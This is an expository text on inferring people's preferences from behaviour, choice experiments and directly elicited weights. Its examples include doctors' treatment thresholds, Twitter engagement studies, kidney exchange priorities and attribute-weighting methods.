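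They also note that ambiguity matters less when the goal is only to copy behaviour. A robot that learns from someone who demonstrates a task on purpose can succeed with the wrong reward function if it ends up doing the right things, but a system that has to find out what a person wants fails if it infers the wrong one.

### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Preferences are harder to infer when people make mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We would assume that the student misjudged the work. But an observer who assumes noisy rationality cannot tell whether the student underestimated the time and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even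 later.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any reward function can explain that behaviour if paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward function and always does what the person did.

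Three explanations fit every purchase the traveller made. The traveller might value an hour at $20 and choose sensibly. They might be indifferent to every flight and buy by habit. Or they might want to waste time and money, but reliably pick the worst flight by their own standards. Watching the traveller in new situations would not show which explanation is right, because a traveller who reliably chooses badly would make the same kind of mistake there too.

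Choosing the simplest explanation may not identify the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes very little extra code, so the third explanation is about as simple as the first. The second may be simpler than either, since it needs only a description of the behaviour and a reward of zero. A realistic explanation also has to state how strong each bias is in each situation, for example why anchors affect offers for chocolate more than offers for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and they support this with informal arguments.

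People can still work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and which ways of pursuing them are reasonable. Researchers can use such assumptions too, but can't confirm them from behaviour alone. Asking the traveller doesn't fully solve the problem, because an answer is also behaviour and is informative only if we assume that people usually try to tell the truth.

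### Adding assumptions about mistakes

One approach is to assume a specific model of human error. Nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so in *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan used simulations to test how much the choice of model matters. They created 20 random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, and gave the simulated people biases such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism. They then measured how much probability an observer assigned to the correct reward function.

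Treating a biased person as noisily rational could lead to worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour. An observer who knew the type of bias, but not its exact strength, did better. When the observer modelled them correctly, most of the biases, at some strengths, made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. In one driving example, a far-sighted driver acts the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed tries to overtake, which reveals the preference.

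Another reply is to learn people's errors from extra data. If we know what someone wants in some tasks, such as a game they are trying to win, we can see how they go wrong and use that to infer what they want in other tasks. Shah and colleagues tested this by training a neural network to reproduce the planning of simulated people who moved around a grid. They also tried a version without known goals, which assumed that people plan almost optimally.

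Learning the biases helped somewhat, but the network planned so inaccurately that an exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions did better. That result is from 2019, and a more accurate network could change it. Even then, people may have different biases in different kinds of task, so their errors in a game may not predict their errors at work.

### What uncertain decisions reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that some situations reveal much more about preferences than others. Its example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who doesn't need it and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. If the chance of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of c(1 − q), and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. The doctor should treat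 when the first is lower, which happens when q is greater than c.

If a doctor treats patients at 12% risk of a heart attack but not at 8%, the doctor's treatment threshold, c, must lie between 0.08 and 0.12. A value of 0.10 would mean that missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly. But if tests always showed for certain who was having a heart attack, every doctor would make the same decisions whatever their value of c, so observing more decisions would not reveal it.

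Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions are enough to estimate c within a margin ε, with at most a probability δ of missing it:

number of decisions ≥ ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

Here d measures how common cases are near the doctor's threshold. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, d is 1, and 185 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 1,845 decisions.

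The method can also handle some mistakes by the decision-maker. For example, a rushed doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can still recover c from about as many decisions as if the doctor had used all the information. An observer who doesn't know which information the doctor ignores can sometimes recover c too, but halving the margin of error then requires up to four times as many decisions.

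This result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's because it assumes that the doctor prefers correct decisions to wrong ones, which rules out the perverse explanation. It also assumes that the observer knows the true risks and that the doctor minimises expected loss using whatever information they consider.

### When clicks stand for values

Social media companies have far more behavioural data than most economists, and typically rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, for example by liking, replying or lingering. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that this can fail even when a company only wants to make its users happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and can't tell whether the guest wants more or hopes the host will take the bowl away.

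In their model, an impulsive side and a reflective side share control of the user's behaviour. The reflective side gains v from each post while it is still interested, but gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each post, it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, the impulsive side may keep the user scrolling, with probability p after each post. If the user visits at all, the averages are

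posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9/10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 14/15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| More compulsive | 9/10 | 5/6 | 15 | 5 |
| Even more compulsive | 9/10 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

A company that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the second feed from the third. If it makes the feed even more compulsive, visits leave users worse off overall, and a user who foresees this quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts.

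The argument depends on the assumption that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Appeals to impulse are also not always harmful, since gripping posts can be worth more to the reflective side too.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how far engagement and stated preferences diverge. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US users of Twitter (now X). For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

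The table compares the engagement-based posts with the newest posts. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
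| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement-based posts overall, so engagement contained some information about what they said they wanted. For political posts, however, engagement-based ranking went against what they said they wanted. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking increased time spent on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to whether people wanted the political posts they saw.

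Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 posts by stated preference and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based selection. But most of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. With so few posts to choose from, the new selection may have lacked civil posts from opponents that readers would have liked. Participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and may have given answers that made them look good.

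Different kinds of engagement also carry different information. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 US users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others and respecting tradition. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, then correlated each person's ranking of the values with how strongly the posts expressed them. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

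People's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm amplified. Posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well. Replies had almost no correlation with Republicans' values (0.06) and a slight negative correlation with Democrats' (−0.07), perhaps because people often reply to argue.

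Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users who argue with a post could therefore see more posts like it. However, they had engagement data with labelled values from only 149 people, and have not tested whether replies cause the mismatch.

### Why cheap data can be costly to interpret

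Companies record purchases and clicks in the course of business, so another million records cost little and take none of the users' time. Most of the effort goes into working out what each person knew, what they could have chosen and what mistakes they tend to make. For example, a record of ticket sales may omit flights that had sold out. Skalse and Abate cite work showing that wrong assumptions about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for inferring rewards.

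Preferences are also harder to infer from purchases when prices respond to demand. Airlines charge more when more people want to fly, so a naive analysis could conclude that high prices attract passengers. To separate the effect of price from the effect of demand, a researcher needs prices that changed for reasons unrelated to demand, or an experiment that varies them at random.

A small survey can help interpret a large set of clicks. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts on seven major platforms. The experts agreed that many companies already predict how users would answer questions about individual posts, and use these predictions in their rankings. They also agreed that this can make users more likely to return. But survey answers are much scarcer than clicks and harder to predict, and engagement still has the most influence on what users see.

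## Inferring preferences from judgements of particular options

Faster flights usually cost more, so it is hard to tell from ticket sales how much travellers care about price and how much about speed. In a choice experiment, the researcher invents the options and can vary price and travel time separately. People choose among these options, and a statistical model estimates how much each attribute contributed to their choices, so they don't have to put a price or weight on any attribute themselves.

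Marketing researchers call this approach conjoint analysis. It began with ratings of whole products, but *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes a gradual move to choices, which resemble real purchases more closely. Some economists still use "conjoint analysis" only for ratings. In health research, choice experiments are the most common way to quantify preferences, according to *The evolving landscape of discrete choice experiments* (2025).

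### Running a choice experiment

The researcher first chooses the attributes and a few realistic levels of each, usually after a pilot study. For flights, the attributes could be price, at $400, $700 or $1,000, and journey time, at 20, 30 or 40 hours.

The number of possible questions grows quickly as attributes are added. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* describes a survey about bowel cancer tests with six attributes at three levels each, which allows 729 different tests and 265,356 pairs. The researchers used only 32 pairs, divided into four sets of eight, and each person answered one set. They added a ninth pair in which one test was clearly better, to check that people were paying attention.

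A small selection has to keep the attributes' effects separate. If every $1,000 flight took 20 hours and every $400 flight took 40, choices would not show whether people disliked high prices or liked short journeys. Researchers therefore often use designs that are orthogonal (the levels of different attributes are uncorrelated) and balanced (each level appears equally often). With three attributes at two levels each, these four of the eight possible flights meet both conditions:

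| Flight | Price | Hours | Checked bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | 20 | Included |
| 2 | $400 | 40 | Not included |
| 3 | $1,000 | 20 | Not included |
| 4 | $1,000 | 40 | Included |

The shortcut assumes that the attributes don't interact. Suppose a traveller doesn't care about bags but places extra value on flights that are both cheap and fast. Only flight 1 is both, and it includes a bag, so the analysis would wrongly attribute half of that extra value to the bag. Using all eight flights would remove the error.

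Researchers can also draw the levels of each option at random, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes for surveys about political candidates. Every combination can appear over many respondents, but some questions will have obvious answers that reveal little about preferences.

Each person typically makes about ten choices, each among two to five options. If the researcher wants to predict how many people will fly at all, one of the options should be "neither".

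### From choices to trade-offs

Suppose 62.2% of respondents choose flight A ($700, 25 hours) over flight B ($550, 35 hours), and 40.1% choose a 22-hour flight for $900 over a 30-hour flight for $700. Under the logit model, if a share P chooses an option, its value exceeds the other option's by ln(P/(1 − P)). This difference is 0.5 for the first pair and −0.4 for the second.

Let p be the value lost per extra dollar and h the value lost per extra hour. Flight A saves ten hours for $150, and the $900 flight saves eight hours for $200, so

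10h − 150p = 0.5

8h − 200p = −0.4

The solution is p = 0.01 and h = 0.2. The model's coefficients are therefore −0.01 per dollar and −0.2 per hour, and an hour is worth 0.2/0.01 = $20. Both coefficients are half as large as the earlier traveller's, so the trade-off is the same but the choices are less predictable.

With more than two pairs, there are usually no two coefficients that match every share exactly, so software finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. The researcher can use them to predict choices between flights that nobody in the survey saw. For example, a 28-hour flight for $600 scores 0.4 higher than flight A, so 60% of people should prefer it.

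### How many choices are enough

If respondents divide their choices equally between the two pairs above, the 95% margin of error on the value of an hour is roughly $45 divided by the square root of the number of choices, so halving the margin takes four times as many choices. Sixteen choices by one person would give an estimate of $20, plus or minus $11. Fifty people making 16 choices each would narrow the margin to about $1.60, provided they all had the same tastes.

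Estimating each person's tastes from their own answers alone would therefore take far more questions than most people would tolerate, so researchers usually pool information across people. A mixed logit model assumes that individual coefficients follow some distribution in the population, and estimates that distribution from everyone's choices. Hierarchical Bayesian estimation also combines each person's answers with the population pattern. According to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), this improves individual estimates when each person answers few questions.

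Suppose one traveller's answers suggest $35 an hour, with a standard error of $6, while values in the population average $20 with a standard deviation of $10. If both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate weights each figure by one over its squared uncertainty:

(35/6² + 20/10²) / (1/6² + 1/10²) = $31

Pooling helps on average but pulls the estimates for unusual people towards the majority. The researcher also has to choose the shape of the distribution in advance, and Da Costa and colleagues think this choice is likely to be arbitrary. The choice can greatly affect the results. For example, if the distribution allows some people to have a price coefficient close to zero, dividing by it gives them an enormous estimated willingness to pay. Some researchers avoid this by estimating the distribution of willingness to pay directly.

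### Choices, rankings and ratings

| Format | Example | What it adds | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | "A or B?" | Easy to answer | Shows order only |
| Ranking | "Put these five flights in order" | Several comparisons at once | Hard with many options |
| Best–worst choice | "Which of these four is best, and which is worst?" | Most of a ranking for two answers | People may judge "worst" differently from "best" |
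| Rating | "Rate A from 0 to 10" | Strength of preference | People use scales differently |
| Rated pair | "How strongly do you prefer A to B?" | Order and strength | More effort than a choice |

A ranking is equivalent to choosing the best flight from the full set, then the best of the remainder, and so on. Analysts can therefore fit rankings with a version of the logit model, and rankings are useful when the sample is small.

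Best–worst choices provide nearly as much information with less work. Naming the best and worst of four flights settles five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two. In a common model, the chance that someone names i as best and j as worst is proportional to exp(v(i) − v(j)). If the options are flight A, flight B and the 22-hour flight for $900, whose values under the coefficients above are −12, −12.5 and −13.4, the model gives a 43% chance that someone will name A as best and the $900 flight as worst. In another version, people see a single flight and choose its most and least attractive features.

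Ratings are simpler to analyze, because ordinary linear regression can estimate the coefficients. But this treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. Combining several people's ratings also assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that these assumptions may explain why the approach never became popular with economists.

### Policy capturing

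Policy capturing uses regression to find the weights behind one judge's ratings. For example, a company's travel manager might rate 40 flights from 0 to 100, and the best-fitting equation might be

rating = 130 − 0.05 × price − 1 × hours

An extra hour costs a flight as many points as an extra $20. Flight A should score 70 and flight B 67.5.

The number of ratings needed depends on how well the equation fits. Suppose the manager's ratings typically differ from its predictions by about 10 points, and journey times have a standard deviation of six hours. If price and time are uncorrelated, 40 ratings would put the effect of an hour between about 0.5 and 1.5 points. In real cases, attributes are often correlated, so more ratings are needed. If price and time had a correlation of −0.9, the same precision would take about five times as many.

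There must also be more ratings than coefficients. In a study that Da Costa and colleagues describe, Van Loon and Decancq (2022) asked 800 older adults to rate seven imaginary lives that differed in six ways, including health, income and social contact. A separate equation for each person would need at least six coefficients and a constant, so it could fit seven ratings perfectly even if they were random. The researchers instead pooled ratings across people.

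An equation can predict the manager's ratings well without describing how the manager thinks. A manager who rejects every flight over $800 and otherwise picks the fastest could give ratings close to the equation's predictions on a typical set of flights.

### Choosing between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm finds swaps that allow as many transplants as possible, but several sets of swaps may reach the maximum, so someone must decide which patients to favour. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used pairwise choices to set these priorities.

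The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes an allocation policy should and should not consider. Eighty mentioned age as something to consider (though the instructions had given it as an example), 53 mentioned health-related behaviour and 44 mentioned general health. The next most popular attribute, having dependents, had only 18 mentions. The researchers kept the top three and gave each two levels, which made eight possible patients. A new group of 289 people then judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 choices. Participants took seven minutes on average and were each paid $1.

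Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which each patient has a positive score s, and the chance of choosing patient i over patient j is s(i)/(s(i) + s(j)). This is the earlier formula with s(i) equal to the exponential of patient i's value.

| Age | Alcoholic drinks | Skin cancer in remission | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | No | 94% | 1.000 |
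| 30 | 1 a month | Yes | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | No | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | No | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Yes | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Yes | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | No | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Yes | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores also show how much each attribute matters relative to the others. On average, being 30 instead of 70 multiplies a patient's score by about 11, drinking rarely by about 8, and having no history of cancer by about 3.5. As with flights, these weights depend on the range of values compared, so the difference between being 30 and being 40 would presumably matter much less.

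A score of 1 against 0.236 means that about 81% of people would choose the first patient. It does not mean that saving the first patient is four times as important, because nearly everyone can agree on a choice that they consider close. The participants also never compared, for example, two patients of one kind with three of another. The researchers therefore used the scores only to break ties between solutions with the same number of transplants.

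In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match whether or not the scores were used. When they were used, the highest-scoring patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. The scores mostly affected pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order made very little difference, so the ranking was enough for this purpose.

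### What a single set of scores hides

The model's 81% could mean that everyone favours the first patient but sometimes errs, or that 81% of people always choose that patient and 19% never do. A tie-breaking rule based on the scores always favours the first patient, which seems reasonable in the first case but ignores the 19% who consistently disagree in the second. If some people cared only about age and others only about drinking, the pooled weights would be a compromise that matched nobody's preferences.

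Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, reanalysed the same choices to estimate how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary across people. Each time a patient and donor entered the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew a new set of weights from the estimated distribution and used it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. Recipients ranked 3.24 out of 8 on average by the drawn weights, where 1 is best, compared with 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. The number of transplants was about the same in all three cases.

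Some of this improvement is built into the test, because the new algorithm is designed to satisfy the same random draws used to measure its success. Random draws could also give two identical patients different priorities on the same day. That might be a fair way to share influence among people who disagree, but survey participants were not asked whether they would accept it.

### When people don't follow the model

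Respondents may ignore some attributes. If half of them look only at price, the pooled estimate of an hour's value will fall between zero and the value the other half places on it. Da Costa and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a respondent skipped an attribute to save effort or doesn't care about it. In a review of 107 environmental studies, Rakotonarivo and colleagues (2016) found that many people reported ignoring attributes, and that 45% of estimates were sensitive to minor changes in design.

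People may also fill in attributes that the researcher left out. Suppose respondents assume that more expensive flights have better seats, and expect 50 cents' worth of extra comfort for each extra dollar. The price coefficient would then shrink from −0.01 to −0.005, and an hour would appear to be worth $40 instead of $20. In other cases, the missing attribute is other people's opinions. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of childhood vaccination in which the views of partners, doctors and others influenced mothers far more than the attributes of the vaccine.

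Long surveys can make these problems worse, because tired people take shortcuts. Researchers check for this by including a pair in which one option is clearly better, by repeating a question, or by testing whether the fitted model predicts choices that weren't used to fit it. They disagree about what to do with people who fail. Of the health studies from 2015 that included a pair with an obvious answer, 46% excluded people who chose the worse option. Excluding them reduces noise in the data but makes the sample less representative.

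A fully attentive person can still follow a rule that an additive model can't represent. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation, and ten of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others considered time on the waiting list only after about five years, when they thought the risk of dying on dialysis became serious. Several dismissed small differences or counted how many attributes favoured each patient. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these rules are, but Freedman and colleagues could not have detected the thresholds because their attributes had only two levels.

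Analysts can handle some of these rules by giving each level of an attribute its own coefficient. For someone who asks only whether a patient has dependents, the coefficients for one and four dependents would be equal. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) goes further with a two-stage model. The model first learns how a person transforms each attribute, for example by applying a threshold, and allows that rule to depend on other attributes. It then combines the results, for example with the Bradley–Terry formula. On kidney choices, this model was at least as accurate as earlier ones and easier to interpret.

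People can also change their minds. Four of Keswani and colleagues' 20 participants did so during the interview. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) also reports that answers were unstable when researchers repeated kidney comparisons.

### Do choice experiments predict real choices?

Health researchers have tested how well stated choices predict real ones by asking people whether they would accept a vaccine, test or treatment and then checking what they did. Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, pooled six such studies with 844 choices. Models based on people's stated choices predicted 75% of the real choices correctly. In about two thirds of the errors, people declined something they were predicted to accept.

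| Analysis | Correct among people who accepted | Correct among people who declined |
|---|---|---|
| Quaife and colleagues, 6 studies | 88% | 34% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 10 studies | 89% | 52% |
| The same, without one team's 3 studies | 85% | 39% |

The models were good at identifying people who would accept, but missed about half of those who would decline. One reason may be that saying yes in a survey takes much less effort than going to a clinic.

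High accuracy can be misleading when almost everyone accepts. In one Dutch study of bowel cancer screening, the model was right for 90% of 568 people, but 92% took the test, so predicting that everyone would take it would have been slightly more accurate. The model in a Dutch study of flu vaccination was more impressive, as it was right 87% of the time when only 65% accepted. Across all the individual results Zhang and colleagues list, the models predicted 83% of 2,956 choices correctly, compared with 72% for always predicting acceptance. Without the three studies by the most successful team, the figures are 69% and 61%.

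That team attributes its results to modelling how people differ in both tastes and consistency. In ISPOR's *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019), team member Esther de Bekker-Grob says choice experiments can predict decisions if the analysis accounts for both. This may be right, but no other team in the review used the same model, so the team's better results could come from how it ran its surveys or which choices it studied. Four of the 14 studies in the review tried several models and compared only the best-performing one with real choices.

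Predictions for whole groups also varied in accuracy. A model predicted that 57% of women in rural Tanzania would prefer to give birth at home, and 61% did. Another predicted that 59% of Dutch breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for high quality, but only 22% did. Most went somewhere closer to home.

None of the 14 studies tested whether people make the same trade-offs in real life. A model could predict who will get vaccinated and still be wrong about how much people would pay, or how much risk they would accept, for a more effective vaccine. Evidence on willingness to pay gives reason for caution. In a review of 57 choice experiments on consumer goods, health, transport and the environment, Haghani and colleagues (2021) found that more than half reported significant hypothetical bias.

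When researchers can sell the goods, they can reduce this bias by picking one of the participant's choices at random and making them buy what they chose. *Can immersive virtual reality be an alternative world for eliciting consumer willingness* notes that people are willing to pay less in these experiments than in hypothetical ones. Such tests are still uncommon, even for groceries. *Measurement and Modeling of Sustainable Food Choice and Purchasing Behavior*, a 2026 review, found only four studies with direct or observed measures of behaviour, and two of those relied on self-reported purchases.

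## Asking for weights and building an explicit value model

Choice experiments need many answers to estimate one person's weights. Decision analysts often ask for the weights directly, which can take a single answer per attribute. They then put the weights into a formula that the person can inspect and correct. But these questions are harder to answer than choices between flights, and different questions can produce very different weights.

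### Six ways to ask for a weight

The traveller in the earlier example values an hour at $20. With fares from $400 to $1,000 and journeys of 20 to 40 hours, the weights are 0.6 for price and 0.4 for time. The table shows how an analyst could ask for these weights and what the traveller would say if they answered perfectly. The questions for swing weighting, trade-offs and the Analytic Hierarchy Process follow *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997).

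| Method | Question | Perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing points | "Divide 100 points between price and time to show how much each matters over these ranges." | 60 and 40 |
| Swing weighting | "You are stuck with a $1,000 flight that takes 40 hours. Which would you improve first, the price to $400 or the time to 20 hours? Give that change 100 points. How many points does the other change deserve?" | Price 100, time 67 |
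| Trade-off | "One flight costs $1,000 and takes 20 hours. Another takes 40 hours. What price would make it equally good?" | $600 |
| Pricing out | "What is the most you would pay to cut the journey from 40 hours to 20?" | $400 |
| Analytic Hierarchy Process | "Which one of these two attributes is more important, and how much more important?" | Price, 1.5 times |
| Self-explicated ratings | "From 0 to 100, how important is price? How important is time?" | For example, 90 and 60 |

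Dividing points gives the weights immediately. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, suspected that the method draws people's attention to the differences between weights rather than their ratios, which are what matter, but they knew of no test of this.

In swing weighting, the analyst divides each attribute's points by the total, so price gets a weight of 100/167, or 0.6. An older method called SMART (Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique) starts with the least important attribute instead of the most important. People give it 10 points and score the others relative to it, so the traveller would give 15 points to price.

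Turning a trade-off answer into weights takes some algebra. The first flight has the best time and the worst price, so its value equals the weight on time. The second has the worst time, and its $600 fare is two thirds of the way from the worst price to the best, so its value is two thirds of the weight on price. If the flights are equally good, the weight on time must be two thirds of the weight on price, which again gives 0.6 for price and 0.4 for time. Pricing out is a trade-off against money. The time range is worth $400 and the price range is worth $600, so time gets a weight of 400/1,000, or 0.4. John and Edwards point out that people can struggle to value some improvements in dollars, and to imagine options that are best in one respect and worst in every other.

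In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), people compare every pair of attributes using whole numbers from 1 to 9, each with a verbal description, such as "slightly more important" for 3. Their answers can conflict. Suppose someone says that price is twice as important as time, time is three times as important as comfort, and price is four times as important as comfort. To be consistent with the first two answers, the third would have to be six. With three attributes, the standard calculation amounts to multiplying each attribute's three ratios (including a ratio of 1 to itself) and taking the cube root. This gives 2.00 for price, 1.14 for time and 0.44 for comfort. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12.

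In a self-explicated survey, people usually also rate how much they like each level of each attribute. The researcher multiplies each rating by the attribute's importance rating and adds up the results. This is quick, but people can rate everything as important.

As attributes are added, the number of questions grows faster for some methods than for others. With ten attributes, trade-offs require nine answers and AHP requires 45. An easier option is to rank the attributes and let SMARTER, a version of SMART, turn the ranks into weights. With two attributes, the weights are always 0.75 and 0.25, even if the person considers the attributes almost equal. For the traveller, those weights would imply that an hour is worth $10.

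### Why "how important is price?" has no answer

The traveller's $20 an hour is a value trade-off. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines this as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. Unlike the weights, the trade-off does not depend on the range of flights available. If no ticket costs more than $700, the price range is worth only $300 to the traveller, and the weights should become 0.43 for price and 0.57 for time.

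Someone who keeps the old weights now gives 0.6 to a range of $300 and 0.4 to a range of 20 hours. Each dollar saved adds 0.002 to value and each hour saved adds 0.02, so an hour is worth $10 instead of $20. This reverses the choice between flight A ($700, 25 hours) and flight B ($550, 35 hours). Flight A costs $150 more but saves ten hours, which were worth $200 at the old rate and are worth only $100 at the new one.

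People often make this mistake. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) had 20 students use SMART to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for a gas plant, then changed the range of one attribute in each problem and asked for new weights. Although the students had been told to consider the ranges, only 19 of the 40 new weights moved in the right direction, and only one was correct.

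A second experiment used a much simpler problem. Students read that gas mileage was twice as important as a car's weight when mileage ranged from 10 to 30 miles per gallon. They then imagined that every car's mileage had doubled, making the range 20 to 60. The researchers reckoned that the ratio of the importance weights should also double, to 4:1. Of 34 students, 24 said that the importance weights should stay the same, and five gave the expected answer.

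The expected answer assumes that each extra mile per gallon is equally valuable. But over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. A student who thought about fuel costs could sensibly have given mileage less weight. This might help explain why, in a second group told that the weights should change, two thirds of the usable answers moved opposite to the expected direction, though Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspect that the instructions were confusing. Neither explanation justifies leaving the weights unchanged.

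Later researchers measured the size of the problem with an index that equals 1 if people adjust their weights fully to a new range and 0 if they don't adjust them at all. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the results. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the index was 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Asking people to compare specific changes therefore greatly reduces the error but doesn't remove it. UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, treats swing weighting as the critical element of such an analysis.

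Monat gives an example of the harm unadjusted weights can do. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and gives mileage, performance and style 0.1 each. If the cheapest car scores 10 on price and the most expensive scores 0, the cheapest beats the most expensive by 7 points to 3 because it costs $200 less, even though it is worse on mileage, performance and style.

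Monat's solution is to let people keep their natural sense of importance and to choose a range that suits it. A television buyer might score prices on a scale from $4,000 to $6,000, based on experience, even if the televisions on offer cost between $5,050 and $5,200. This works only if the buyer has the same range in mind when stating the weight, and the evidence for that is mixed. In work that Monat reviews, Beattie and Baron (1991) found that people ignored the range in five of six experiments. The exception used invented scales unlike anything familiar to people, which suggests that people otherwise rely on ranges of their own. But in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993), weights stated over an intuitive range were no better than weights for other ranges.

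Incorrect weights do not always lead to a bad choice. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, correcting the weights would have changed the best option in only three of 40 cases. John and Edwards explain when the weights matter. If good features tend to go together, almost any weights will favour the same options. But people don't need a model to reject a flight that is both slower and more expensive than another. Among the remaining flights, the cheaper ones are slower, so the best choice depends on the weights.

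### Why splitting an attribute adds weight

Suppose an analyst replaces journey time with two attributes, flying time and waiting time, which each vary by ten hours. If every hour is still worth $20, each attribute should get a weight of 0.2, for the same total of 0.4 as before. In practice, people tend to give the two attributes more than 0.4 in total. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives described by a total of three to six attributes in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This happened with several methods, but the effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred weights from judgements of whole options.

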